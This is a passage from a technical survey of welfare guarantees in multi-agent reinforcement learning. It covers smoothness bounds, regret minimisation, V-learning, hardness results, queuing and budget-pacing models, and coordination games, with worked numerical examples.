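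Smoothness avoids this problem because the inequality must hold for all outcomes of a step, not just its equilibria. Inequalities with the same λ and μ can then be added. In this example, both steps satisfy the inequality with λ = μ = 1/2, so the theorem guarantees 1/3 of the optimum.

| | Step 2 alone | Step 3 alone | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst equilibrium, as a share of the optimum | 1/2 | 1 | 7/16 |
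| Best smoothness bound | 1/3 | 1 | 2/5 |

The bound of 2/5 comes from treating the whole game as a one-shot game and choosing λ = 1 and μ = 3/2. Checking the steps separately avoids computing any values, but it lowers the guarantee to 1/3, because the same λ and μ have to fit both steps and step 2 allows no guarantee above 1/3.

### Soft policy iteration

The theorem bounds the welfare of equilibria but does not give agents a way to find one. Zhang and colleagues provide an algorithm for the case where each step has a potential, a function φ(s, a) that changes by the same amount as rᵢ whenever agent i changes its own state and action. Leonardos and colleagues showed by example that potentials for single states do not, in general, make a Markov game a potential game. They do when agents move independently and use local policies, because the two plays in the proof above can be combined in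 the same way for φ as for the rewards. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* uses the same condition and notes that it is typically easier to verify than a potential for the values.

In each iteration, every agent estimates an averaged Q-value for each of its own states and actions. This is the total reward it can expect for the rest of the episode, averaged over where the others are likely to be and what they are likely to do. It then updates its policy by

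new policy = (1 − η) × old policy + η × (the action with the highest Q-value in each state).

With η = 1, this would be ordinary policy iteration, in which each agent switches completely to its best response. That can fail when agents switch at the same time. Two agents at the same site may both see that the other site is empty, move there, and then move back. Smaller steps, which shrink like 1/√t with the iteration number t, prevent such cycles.

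Each agent uses episodes of random actions to estimate how its own state changes, and episodes played with the current policies to estimate its expected rewards. It then estimates the Q-values by working backwards from the last step. As printed, the reward estimate requires an agent to know what it would have earned from actions it did not take, which an independent learner cannot observe. This doesn't matter when rewards depend only on states. The later algorithm for partially observable games avoids the problem by having agents explore at random and average only the rewards they receive.

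Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of episodes needed to reach a total Nash gap of ε contains the term

n⁴H⁷ / (c⁶ε⁴),

where n is the number of agents and H the number of steps. The constant c is a lower bound on the probability that an agent is in any given local state at any given step, whatever its policy. The bound is polynomial in the number of agents, but c can be tiny. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, they put c at (1/49) × (1/6)¹⁰, which makes 1/c⁶ almost 10⁵⁷. Their simulation used about 82,000 episodes.

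### A dynamic covering game

The experiment extends the static covering game to agents that move around a grid. At each step, an agent covers the cells around its position, and welfare is the total value of all cells that at least one agent covers. Zhang and colleagues compare three ways of rewarding the agents:

- **Identical interest:** every agent receives the full welfare.
- **Marginal contribution:** each agent receives the value of the cells that only it covers.
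- **Utility sharing:** each of the k agents covering a cell receives f(k) times its value, where f decreases with k.

*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) studies the last form for static problems and notes that all such games are congestion games, so they have pure equilibria.

The first two rules have the same equilibria. The two rewards differ only by what the others would achieve without the agent, which it cannot influence. (This again relies on independent movement and local policies.)

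For the second and third rules, we can verify smoothness one cell at a time. Marginal contribution is the special case where f(1) = 1 and f(k) = 0 for larger k. Take any nonincreasing f with f(1) = 1, set λ = 1, and let μ be the largest value of k f(k) − f(k+1). The inequality then says that the agents' total loss from switching one at a time is at most (1 + μ) v(s) − v(s⋆). For a cell of value 1 that k agents currently cover, there are three cases:

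- If the optimum also covers the cell, the agents now receive k f(k), and after the switches at least one of them receives f(k+1) or more. The loss is at most k f(k) − f(k+1), which is at most μ.
- If the optimum does not cover it, the agents lose k f(k). This is at most μ + f(k+1), and therefore at most 1 + μ.
- If only the optimum covers it, k is 0 and every agent that switches to the cell receives f(1) = 1. The agents gain at least 1, as required.

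Under marginal contribution, k f(k) − f(k+1) is largest at k = 1, where it equals 1. So μ = 1, and every equilibrium has at least half of the optimal welfare. This also holds under identical interest, which has the same equilibria. The bound does not depend on the number of agents, unlike the condition of Mao and colleagues in the previous section, which requires each member of a team to secure its share of the optimum alone. With three agents in three different corners of a grid, that share would be about a third.

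A better sharing rule, which Zhang and colleagues take from Gairing's 2009 work on static covering games, is

f(k) = (k−1)! × (1/k! + 1/(k+1)! + 1/(k+2)! + …) / (e − 1).

This choice of f makes k f(k) − f(k+1) equal to 1/(e−1), or about 0.58, for every k, which raises the bound to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. An agent receives the full value of a cell that it covers alone, about 42% if two agents cover it, and about 25% if three do. If k agents instead split the value equally, the difference would be 1 − 1/(k+1), which approaches 1 in large groups, and the bound would fall towards 1/2.

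In the simulation, three agents start at random positions on a 7×7 grid and take ten steps. Three corners each contain three cells worth 1, and all other cells are worth 0. An agent covers the 3×3 area around it, so it can cover all the valuable cells in a corner at once. It can move in four directions, but a random move replaces its chosen one with probability 1/3. Even in this small game, each agent has 4⁴⁹⁰ (about 10²⁹⁵) deterministic local policies, while there are only 49³ = 117,649 joint positions.

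With all three reward rules, the Nash gap fell almost to zero and welfare reached about 50. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an optimum of about 70, which gives a ratio of about 71%, above both bounds. This is consistent with the theorem but tests it only weakly, because the ratio describes the equilibria that the algorithm reached, and the worst equilibrium may have lower welfare. The experiment also shows no advantage for Gairing's rule, which improves the worst-case guarantee but need not improve a typical outcome. Since the Nash gap was almost zero, further training of the same kind would probably not have raised welfare much.

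### States that nobody influences

The proof becomes simpler still if the state changes independently of play. *Contextual Games* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2021) studies repeated games in which all players see a context, such as the current capacity of each road, before they act. The contexts can follow any sequence. The natural measure of performance is contextual regret, which compares a player's total reward with that of the best fixed policy from contexts to actions.

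Suppose the game is (λ, μ)-smooth in every context. A player who had acted differently would have faced the same contexts, so the proof of the extension theorem still holds with contextual regret in place of ordinary regret. If every player's average contextual regret tends to zero, long-run average welfare is at least λ/(1+μ) times what the best joint policy from contexts to actions would have achieved.

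If the smoothness parameters vary with the context, the bound has to use the smallest λ and the largest μ. Sessa and colleagues describe their constants as the worst case, but the formula in their paper uses the largest λ and the smallest μ, which cannot be right. Suppose half of the rounds are the covering game, with λ = μ = 1, and in the other half each of the two agents receives 1 whatever they do, so λ = 1 and μ = 0. The printed formula would guarantee the full optimum. But agents who play (x, nothing) in every covering round have no regret, and their average welfare is 1.5 out of a possible 2. The corrected formula guarantees half of the optimum.

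Learning also takes longer than in a single repeated game, because players must learn what to do in each context. Sessa and colleagues cite an algorithm that requires a player to observe only its own rewards and has contextual regret of order √(TK|Z| log K) over T rounds, for K actions and |Z| contexts. With five actions and 100 contexts, and ignoring constants, reducing average regret to 0.01 takes about eight million rounds. Their own algorithm assumes that similar contexts and actions lead to similar rewards, which makes its regret depend less on K. But each player must also observe the others' actions, or at least an aggregate such as the traffic on each road.

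They tested it in a simulation of the Sioux Falls road network, with 528 agents who each had five possible routes and road capacities that changed at random. Agents who took the capacities into account had shorter travel times and caused less congestion than agents who ran a similar algorithm that ignored them. The experiment compared the algorithm with other learning methods, not with the optimum, so it does not show how tight the smoothness bound is.

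### Games in which agents change one another's states

In most Markov games, agents share a state that all of them influence, so neither proof applies. Garrido-Merchán lists as an open problem whether a smoothness condition on each state can be turned into a bound on the discounted welfare of independent learners, and how much weaker that bound would be. He ranks this among the three most important open problems between game theory and reinforcement learning because a solution would provide a welfare guarantee that people could check in practice.

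In the game with the resting agents, the stage rewards are as smooth as possible in every state, but the worst equilibrium still has at most 1% of the optimal welfare. So no condition on stage rewards alone can guarantee high welfare at every equilibrium. Any condition that does must also restrict how the agents' actions affect future states.

*Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) obtains a bound for general Markov games by changing the benchmark. In its equilibrium concept, an agent considers changing only its current action, and all agents follow their existing policies afterwards. Under a condition called Markov smoothness, the agents are guaranteed a share of the best stage welfare available in each state they visit. The guarantee does not cover whether they visit good states. The two resting agents would do perfectly by this standard, since they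 earn the most possible in a single step in both of the states they visit.

D'Andrea and Light also give welfare guarantees for games in which the next state depends on a weighted aggregate of everyone's actions, so each agent in a large population has little influence. Even then, equilibria can be far from optimal. Suppose the probability of reaching the good state equals the fraction of agents who work. With more than 100 agents, working raises an agent's own expected reward in the second step by less than the 0.01 it would earn by resting. Everyone therefore rests, and the group again earns 1% of what it could.

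## Whether independent learners can keep regret low in Markov games

The extension theorem also covers smooth Markov games if we treat each whole policy as a strategy. Agents with low regret then achieve on average at least λ/(1+μ) of the optimal welfare. In a one-shot game, any agent can keep its regret low by running a standard algorithm, whatever the others do. But an agent in a Markov game has far too many policies to treat each one as a separate strategy, so it needs a method that learns state by state.

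Such methods work if only the rewards change between episodes. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, cite an algorithm for this case with regret of order √(H³S²AK) over K episodes of H steps, for S states and A actions. But other agents' policies also affect the transitions. When those policies change between episodes, so does how often the learner visits each state, as with the changing partner discussed earlier. Low regret in every state then no longer guarantees low regret overall.

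### Arbitrary opponents

Tian and colleagues proved that an agent may need exponentially many episodes if it cannot see its opponent's actions. Their example works like a combination lock. At each step the agent is in state 0 or state 1, and only one of these is on the path to a reward at the end of the episode. From that state, only one of the two actions, also labelled 0 and 1, stays on the path. A secret bit for that step determines whether that action's label matches the state's.

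The secret bits never change, so one fixed policy would earn the reward in every episode. But the opponent randomly changes which label is on the path each episode, so the agent cannot tell whether it is still on the path, and it sees a reward only if it guesses all H bits correctly. Its regret over K episodes is at least of order min{√(2^H K), K}, so it grows in proportion to K until K reaches about 2^H, which is about a billion for 30 steps.

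The earlier parity argument shows only that computing a good policy takes too long. In the combination lock, the agent lacks information, so unlimited computing power would not help. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) reviews results for the case where opponents reveal their full policies after each episode. With this information, an algorithm called DORIS has regret of order √T over T episodes even against arbitrary opponents, although its computations take exponential time.

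An agent that sees its opponent's actions can still have high regret. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) proves this for an opponent that plays the same policy in every episode, where the policy depends on the history of the episode. The opponent can track a hidden variable that its actions only hint at, so the agent cannot see the true state of the decision process it faces. Over K episodes of H steps, the agent's regret against the best Markov policy, which depends only on the current state and step, is at least of order min{K, 2^H}, even in a game of constant size.

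An agent can achieve low regret against a weaker benchmark, the minimax value, which is the most it can guarantee itself when everyone else works against it. Tian and colleagues obtain regret of order K^(2/3) against this value, and their bound does not depend on the number of actions the opponents have. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) proves a bound of order H^(3/2) S √(AK) against a stricter benchmark, the empirical Nash value. Both results allow arbitrary opponents whose actions the agent cannot see.

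The minimax value is usually too low to give a good welfare bound. Suppose ten agents each cover one of ten sites, each site is worth 1, and each agent receives its marginal contribution. The other nine agents can cover all the sites except a random one, so an agent can guarantee itself only 1/10. The ten guarantees add up to 1, out of an optimal welfare of 10. Low regret against fixed strategies would guarantee a welfare of 5, because this is a valid utility game.

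### All agents running the same algorithm

The welfare bound holds if the agents have low regret when they learn together, even if they would not have low regret against arbitrary opponents. Foster and colleagues asked whether any efficient algorithm achieves low regret when all agents run it independently, and proved three negative results.

| Players | Policies the agents may play | What is impossible | Assumption |
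|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Markov | Low regret in polynomial time | PPAD ≠ P |
| 3 | Any | Low regret in polynomial time | PPAD ⊄ RP |
| m, in an unknown game | Any | Low regret with fewer than 2^Ω(m) queries to the game | None |

PPAD is a class of problems that includes computing a Nash equilibrium, and researchers widely believe that its hardest problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. The second assumption extends this belief to randomised algorithms (the class RP). The first two results hold even if the algorithm's designer knows the game. All three hold even if a central program chooses all the agents' policies, as long as the agents randomise independently within each episode.

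The proof for two players starts from a one-shot game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find, and builds a Markov game in which the players repeat it H times per episode. Suppose an algorithm produces T joint policies with low regret. Now draw one of them at random and let one player deviate:

1. In the first few steps, the deviator watches its opponent's actions and works out which of the T policies the opponent is using.
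2. For the rest of the episode, it plays a best response to that policy.
3. Low regret means that this deviation gains little for either player. Somewhere among the T policies, the two players must therefore already be playing approximate best responses to each other, which is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

One can find this equilibrium by checking every policy, state and step. An efficient low-regret algorithm would therefore solve a problem believed to be intractable. The argument holds only if T is less than exponential in the size of the game, since otherwise the deviator has too many candidate policies to tell apart.

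If policies can depend on history, the opponent could notice the deviation and punish it. Foster and colleagues therefore add a third player, who advises one of the others on what to play and earns whatever that player would gain by following the advice. The others cannot punish the adviser, because it can always earn at least zero.

The deviations in these proofs rely on memory, which can raise an agent's reward even in a two-step game. In another example by Foster and colleagues, an opponent picks one of two actions at random in the first step and repeats it in the second. The agent earns 1/2 in the first step if the opponent plays action 1, and 1/2 in the second step if it matches the opponent's action. Every Markov policy earns 1/2 in total on average. An agent that remembers its first reward can work out the opponent's next action and match it, which raises its average total to 3/4.

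The smoothness proof does not need deviations of this kind, because it compares each agent only with πᵢ⋆, its part of a joint policy that maximises welfare. A central planner choosing everyone's actions faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so some deterministic Markov policy is optimal. Low regret against Markov policies, which the three hardness results do not rule out, is therefore enough for the welfare bound.

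Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022) achieved this kind of regret in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games*. If all agents run their algorithm, each agent's regret against Markov policies is of order T^(3/4), times a polynomial in the number of agents, states, steps and actions. In a smooth Markov game, average welfare therefore approaches λ/(1+μ) of the optimum with an error of order T^(−1/4). The algorithm makes every agent's policy change slowly, whereas Radanovic and colleagues had to assume this of the partner. Visit frequencies then also change slowly, so low regret in each state again helps keep overall regret low. Foster and colleagues point out that the result assumes the agents know the game.

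*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* describes this earlier result as limited to games where agents do not affect one another's transitions. Foster and colleagues mention no such restriction, and such games would have no changing visit frequencies to control.

The same 2026 paper proves a regret bound that also covers history-dependent deviations. Its algorithm is a form of optimistic learning in which agents learn more slowly at early steps than at late ones, since a policy change at an early step alters the visits to all later states. In a two-step game, for example, the learning rates are of order T^(−4/7) in the first step and T^(−1/7) in the second. Each agent's regret is then of order

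T^((3H−2)/(3H+1)).

For H = 1 this is T^(1/4), but the exponent approaches 1 as the horizon grows. With ten steps, average regret falls as T^(−3/31), so an average regret of 0.1 takes about 20 billion episodes if we ignore constants. With the paper's constants, two agents with two actions each would need about 10⁵⁷ episodes. This slow rate is consistent with the hardness results, which do not rule out low regret after exponentially many episodes. For welfare alone, the exponent is lower than Erez and colleagues' 3/4 only in games of up to three steps.

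The basic version assumes that after each episode, every agent learns the exact expected total reward of each of its actions in each state. In a second version, agents observe only their own trajectories, as independent learners do. They hold their policies fixed for a block of episodes, estimate these expected rewards, and then update their policies. This increases the number of episodes by a polynomial factor and requires that play reach every state with some minimum probability.

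In discounted games, rewards far in the future hardly matter, so the agents can ignore everything after about log(1/ε) steps. They then need a quasi-polynomial number of episodes to reach accuracy ε, with an exponent that grows like log(1/ε). The paper also proves that, if the hardest PPAD problems take exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm reaches inverse-polynomial accuracy with independently randomising agents for any fixed discount factor.

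Discounted games raise a separate difficulty if the agents aim for stationary policies, which do not depend on the step. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that computing even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, including for two players who take turns. This result does not apply if policies can depend on the step.

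### V-learning

V-learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium without guaranteeing low regret along the way. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, describe it as a way to turn a bandit algorithm into a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each state and step, an agent stores an estimate V of its future reward, a count of its visits, and a separate bandit algorithm that chooses its actions. The estimates start at the highest possible value. On the t-th visit to a state at a given step, the agent does the following:

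1. It draws an action from that state's bandit algorithm and observes its own reward r and the next state.
2. It updates its estimate to (1 − α)V + α(r + V_next + β), and caps the result at the highest possible value. Here V_next is its estimate for the next state, β is a bonus for uncertainty, and α = (H+1)/(H+t).
3. It tells the bandit algorithm that the chosen action had a loss of (H − r − V_next)/H.

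In V-learning, an agent does not need to know what the other agents did. It stores only one value per state and step, and its bandit algorithms handle changes in the other agents' behaviour. Many earlier algorithms instead estimate a value for every joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

After K episodes, the agents build their final policies from the record of training. They first pick a random past episode. At each step, they pick one of the visits to the current state before that episode and play the action probabilities they used then. The episode of that visit then becomes the cutoff for the next step. All agents must receive a shared random seed once so that they pick the same visits.

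This joint policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of ε after order H⁵SA/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where A is the largest number of actions any one agent has. The best earlier bound had the product of all agents' action counts in place of A, which for ten agents with ten actions each is 10¹⁰ instead of 10. V-learning still needs a lot of data, since with ten steps, 100 states, ten actions and an error of 1 out of a maximum total reward of 10, the formula gives 100 million episodes. Jin and colleagues also obtain a correlated equilibrium by using bandit algorithms with low internal regret, but this adds another factor of A to the bound.

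Because α changes over time, recent visits count for more than old ones, and the bandit algorithm has to keep a weighted form of regret low. Mao and colleagues simplified this in their 2021 paper on decentralised learning by dividing the visits to each state and step into stages, each about 1 + 1/H times as long as the last. At the end of a stage, the agent replaces V with the average from that stage plus a bonus, and restarts its bandit algorithm. All visits in a stage count equally, so a standard bandit algorithm such as Exp3 is enough. The bound on the number of episodes matches Jin and colleagues'.

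V-learning's equilibrium guarantee covers only the final policies. During training, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and the agents play independent Markov policies, so the first hardness result implies that their regret against all deviations cannot always be low. Foster and colleagues note that agents with shared randomness can instead keep regret to order T^(2/3) by training for the first T^(2/3) episodes and then playing V-learning's output.

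### Smoothness and V-learning's output

V-learning's output is correlated and depends on past states, whereas the smoothness conditions for Markov games cover independent Markov policies. We can deal with the correlation by averaging. Once all the random choices of past visits are fixed, what remains is a joint policy in which the agents act independently, though still in response to past states. Foster and colleagues write the output π̂ explicitly as a mixture of such policies. Suppose each of them satisfies Chen and colleagues' summed smoothness condition. Averaging over the mixture gives

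Σᵢ Vᵢ(πᵢ⋆, π̂₋ᵢ) ≥ λ W⋆ − μ W(π̂).

Since π̂ is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, the earlier bound for approximate Nash equilibria with N agents carries over:

W(π̂) ≥ λ/(1+μ) × W⋆ − Nε/(1+μ).

A three-agent game shows that the dependence on past states is a real problem. Agents 1 and 2 each decide whether to stay or go. If both stay, the episode ends and nobody earns anything. If at least one goes, play passes through a state that shows who went and then reaches a final state, where agent 3 awards a prize of 1 to agent 1 or agent 2. Agent 3 always earns 0. The optimal welfare is 1.

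If agent 3 uses a Markov policy, the probability p that it gives agent 1 the prize does not depend on who went. By going, agent 1 can secure p and agent 2 can secure 1 − p. These add up to 1, so the summed condition holds for all Markov policies with λ = 1 and μ = 0, and every Markov equilibrium is optimal. But if agent 3 remembers the previous state and always gives the prize to the agent that stayed, neither agent gains by going alone, so both staying is an equilibrium with zero welfare. V-learning's output can depend on past states in this way, and its guarantee does not exclude such an equilibrium.

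To apply the welfare bound to V-learning's output, we therefore need the smoothness inequality to hold also for independent policies that depend on past states. This follows from the Markov condition if each state can be reached from only one previous state, because the current state then determines all the past states.

Mao and colleagues' separate condition for each agent needs no such addition. By the earlier substitution argument, it implies that πᵢ⋆ guarantees agent i a share λ/(1+μ) of Vᵢ⋆ whatever Markov policies the others use. Opponents trying to minimise agent i's reward while it follows πᵢ⋆ face an ordinary Markov decision process, in which memory gives them no advantage. The same guarantee therefore holds against history-dependent policies, and V-learning's output gives agent i at least λ/(1+μ) × Vᵢ⋆ − ε. But this share can be zero, as in the covering game.

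Another solution is to use an algorithm whose output is Markov. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang's SPoCMAR finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the agents' joint action probabilities depend only on the current state and step. The agents would behave the same way if a joint action were drawn for every state and step before the episode began. The output is therefore a mixture of independent Markov policies, and the summed condition applies directly. SPoCMAR needs on the order of 1/ε³ episodes instead of 1/ε², and its agents must share random bits both during training and when they use the final policy.

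### Queues and budgets

Researchers have proved welfare bounds for learning agents in two specific models where an agent's past actions affect its future opportunities. The proofs do not use a smoothness condition for Markov games.

In *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, Gaitonde and Tardos (2020) study queues that compete for servers. Packets arrive at each queue at random. At every step, each queue with packets waiting sends its oldest one to a server of its choice. Each server tries to process only the oldest packet it receives, succeeds with a fixed probability, and returns all the others. Backlogs therefore carry over from step to step. Gaitonde and Tardos ask how much capacity the system needs to keep the backlogs from growing without limit.

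If every queue has low regret, measured by the number of packets it clears, twice the capacity that a central coordinator would need is enough, and no smaller factor works in general. The rule that older packets go first matters because a queue that has fallen far behind loses a server only to even older packets. It can therefore find capacity unless the servers are already busy with other long-delayed packets.

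These learners are myopic because they judge a server by its immediate success rate and ignore how their choices affect future backlogs. In *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2021), Gaitonde and Tardos consider queues that choose fixed probabilities for the servers to maximise their long-run success rate. At every equilibrium among these patient queues, a factor of e/(e−1), about 1.58, is enough. This result does not show that learning queues would reach such an equilibrium.

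*Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies bidders who each have a fixed budget for a long series of auctions, so money spent now is unavailable later. Each bidder multiplies its value by a factor of at most 1 to get its bid. After each auction, it lowers the factor if it paid more than its average budget per round and raises it if it paid less. The paper measures liquid welfare, which counts the value each bidder receives only up to its budget.

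If all bidders use this rule, expected liquid welfare over the whole series is at least half of the optimum, up to an error that vanishes over time. The bound holds for first-price and second-price auctions, even if the bidding doesn't converge or the bidders' values are correlated. Roughly, when a bidder is reducing its bids, it is spending at its planned rate, so its winnings already account for its share of the budget. Otherwise, it bids its full value, so it loses an item only when the winner pays at least that much. This argument relies on the update rule itself, so the bound does not extend to every algorithm with low regret.

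## Coordination games and the gap between any equilibrium and the best one

A smoothness bound applies to every equilibrium of a game, so it cannot exceed the share of optimal welfare that the worst equilibrium achieves. It can show that a game has no very bad equilibria, but if one exists, the bound gives no reason to expect learners to avoid it. This limitation matters most in coordination games, where agents do well only if their choices match.

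### A two-agent example

Two agents each choose A or B and receive the same reward: 1 if both choose A, 1/2 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. The best possible reward is 1, so their expected reward equals the share of optimal welfare they achieve.

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are pure equilibria, so the worst pure equilibrium achieves 1/2. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other agent plays A with probability p, then A earns p and B earns (1 − p)/2. The two payoffs are equal at p = 1/3, where each is 1/3.

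Every coarse correlated equilibrium gives each agent an expected reward of at least 1/3. Suppose an agent plays A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. Its expected reward is 1/3 × 1 if the other agent plays A and 2/3 × 1/2 if the other agent plays B, which is 1/3 either way. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, neither agent can gain by committing to A or to B, so neither can gain by committing to this mixture, and each must already expect at least 1/3.

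Welfare is the sum of the two rewards, so the optimal welfare is 2. The smoothness inequality, applied to each agent switching alone to the optimal action A, gives a weaker bound.

| Joint choice s | W(s) | Sum of payoffs after lone switches to A | Condition on λ and μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 2 | 2 | 2 ≥ 2λ − 2μ |
| (A, B) or (B, A) | 0 | 1 | 1 ≥ 2λ |
| (B, B) | 1 | 0 | 0 ≥ 2λ − μ |

The second row requires λ ≤ 1/2 and the third requires μ ≥ 2λ. The ratio λ/(1+μ) is largest at λ = 1/2 and μ = 1, where it is 1/4.

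The bound falls below 1/3 because the smoothness proof uses only switches to A. Suppose the agents play (B, B) half of the time and each of the two mismatches a quarter of the time. They earn 1/4 on average. An agent that always played A would also earn 1/4, because the other agent plays A a quarter of the time, so this switch does not rule the distribution out. Switching to always playing B would rule it out, because that earns 3/8, but the proof does not use that switch.

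Using the mixture (1/3, 2/3) as the deviation instead of A fixes this. The payoffs that the two agents would each get by switching alone then sum to 2/3 at every joint choice, which is 1/3 of the optimum. The inequality therefore holds with λ = 1/3 and μ = 0, and the bound rises to 1/3. The rest of the proof is unchanged, because each agent could have committed to the mixture in advance.

The condition that Mao and colleagues impose on each agent separately gives no guarantee here. At (A, B), agent 1 already plays its part of the optimum and earns 0, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ λ. As in the substitution argument, playing A guarantees an agent only 0. The mixture would again help, guaranteeing each agent 1/3, but their definition does not allow it.

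The same calculations work for any reward b between 0 and 1 at (B, B).

| Guarantee | b = 1/2 | General b |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pure equilibrium | 1/2 | b |
| Worst mixed or coarse correlated equilibrium | 1/3 | b/(1+b) |
| Summed smoothness, switches to A | 1/4 | b/(1+2b) |
| Summed smoothness, switches to the best mixture | 1/3 | b/(1+b) |
| Separate condition for each agent | 0 | 0 |

All the guarantees approach 0 as b approaches 0. At b = 1 both pure equilibria are optimal, as when drivers choose which side of the road to use, but the smoothness bound with switches to A is still only 1/3.

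Adding agents can lower the welfare of the worst equilibrium. Suppose four agents earn 1 if all choose A, 1/2 if all choose B, and nothing otherwise. If two choose A and two choose B, no agent can make all four agree by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium with zero welfare. The price of anarchy is therefore 0, so no choice of deviations in a smoothness proof can give a positive lower bound.

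These guarantees do not predict what learners will do. As in the earlier coordination table, the starting point determines which pure equilibrium independent gradient learners reach. With two agents and b = 1/2, they reach (A, A) seven times in nine from a uniformly random start and earn 8/9 on average. A smoothness bound does not depend on the starting point, so it cannot distinguish this game from one in which learners nearly always end at the worse equilibrium.

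### When every equilibrium is optimal

At the opposite extreme, λ/(1+μ) = 1, so every equilibrium is optimal and the average welfare of no-regret learners approaches the optimum. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2023) proves that learners can also reach a Nash equilibrium in such games, which low regret alone does not ensure.

Their main algorithm is optimistic gradient descent. Each player takes gradient steps on its own payoff and, as in Optimistic Hedge, uses last round's payoffs as a prediction of the next. The proof has four steps:

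1. Smoothness implies that the players' regrets over T rounds sum to at least λT W(s⋆) − (1+μ) Σₜ W(sᵗ). If λ = 1 + μ, this is (1+μ) times the total shortfall from the optimum, so the sum of regrets cannot be negative.
2. The regret bound for optimistic learning limits the same sum from above, by a constant minus a multiple of the players' total squared movement.
3. The total squared movement is therefore bounded by a constant, however long the players continue, so in some rounds they hardly move.
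4. A player whose gradient steps hardly move it has little to gain from any other strategy.

The players therefore reach an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium within order 1/ε² rounds. In other games the sum of regrets can be very negative, so step 2 does not rule out the players changing their strategies forever.

The result covers all two-player constant-sum games. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 if the choices match and player 2 earns 1 if they differ, so every outcome has welfare 1. A player who switches to randomising equally earns 1/2 on average whatever the other does, so the two players' payoffs from switching alone also sum to 1. The inequality therefore holds with λ = 1 + μ for any μ > −1. Ordinary gradient descent and Hedge need not converge in these games, so the optimistic prediction matters.

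The theorem, like the fast regret rates for optimistic learning, requires more feedback than an independent learner receives. It also assumes that each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy. In a Markov game, an agent's value is not linear in its table of action probabilities, because those probabilities multiply over the steps of an episode.

### The Minty condition

Anagnostides and Sandholm also connect smoothness with the Minty condition from optimisation theory. A game satisfies this condition if there is a joint strategy s⋆ such that, for every s,

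Σᵢ uᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ(s).

In words, if the players switch to s⋆ one at a time from any starting point, their gains never add up to a loss. When λ = 1 + μ, the smoothness inequality is

Σᵢ uᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢ) ≥ W(s) + (1+μ)(W(s⋆) − W(s)).

This is the Minty condition plus a term that grows with the distance from the optimum. In constant-sum games the extra term is zero, so the two conditions are the same.

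In other games, the Minty condition alone does not imply high welfare. It holds in the prisoner's dilemma when s⋆ is mutual defection, because a player who switches to defection always gains. Optimistic gradient descent therefore finds this equilibrium, which has only a third of the optimal welfare in the earlier version of the game.

The Minty condition also explains why smoothness can never prove full efficiency in a coordination game. At a strict equilibrium, any player who switches alone loses. If a game has two strict equilibria, at least one differs from s⋆, and the players' gains from switching alone from that equilibrium to their strategies in s⋆ sum to a negative number, which violates the condition. A game with λ/(1+μ) = 1 can therefore have at most one strict equilibrium. Smoothness thus cannot prove full efficiency even for the choice of which side of the road to drive on, where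 both strict equilibria are optimal.

### Efficient equilibria can still be hard to reach

This convergence result requires more than all equilibria being optimal. If we add to any two-player game a third player who has no choices and whose payoff makes the total constant, every outcome becomes optimal and the price of anarchy is 1, but finding an equilibrium is as hard as in the original game. An algorithm that found accurate approximate equilibria in polynomial time for all such games would solve every problem in PPAD, the class introduced in the previous section.

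Anagnostides and Sandholm give an example based on Shapley's game, in which two players each choose one of three strategies. If they choose the same one, neither earns anything. Otherwise exactly one of them earns 1, and the other can always become the one who earns 1 by switching strategies. Anagnostides and Sandholm add 1 to both players' payoffs and introduce a third player, who receives the rest of a total of 3. In their simulation with a learning rate of 0.01, the Nash gap of optimistic gradient descent never fell below 0.1875.

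Dividing the smoothness inequality by 1 + μ shows what goes wrong:

W(s) + (the players' total gain from lone switches)/(1+μ) ≥ λ/(1+μ) × W(s⋆).

If μ grows without limit, the gains drop out and only a comparison of welfare remains. A constant-sum game satisfies this comparison trivially, with a ratio of 1, but the comparison contains no information about incentives. The theorem therefore requires finite λ and μ, and no finite pair gives a ratio of 1 in the three-player example.

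### Ratios near 1 and far from it

If the ratio is 1 − ε, with ε small, the sum of regrets can be negative, but only by an amount proportional to εT. The players may then keep changing their strategies slightly, and their gains from deviating need not shrink to zero. Anagnostides and Sandholm prove that in at least one round the squared gains sum to at most order L × W⋆ × ε, where W⋆ is the optimal welfare and L measures how quickly payoffs change with the players' strategies. If L stays bounded and W⋆ grows in proportion to the number of players, a typical player's gain in that round is at most of order √ε, though a small fraction of players could gain much more.

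The theorem's constants are large, so its bound is useful only when the ratio is very close to 1. With two strategies per player, an optimum of 1 per player, L = 1 and μ = 0, the formula bounds the average squared gain by 272ε. Guaranteeing a typical gain of 0.1 or less therefore requires a ratio of about 0.99996.

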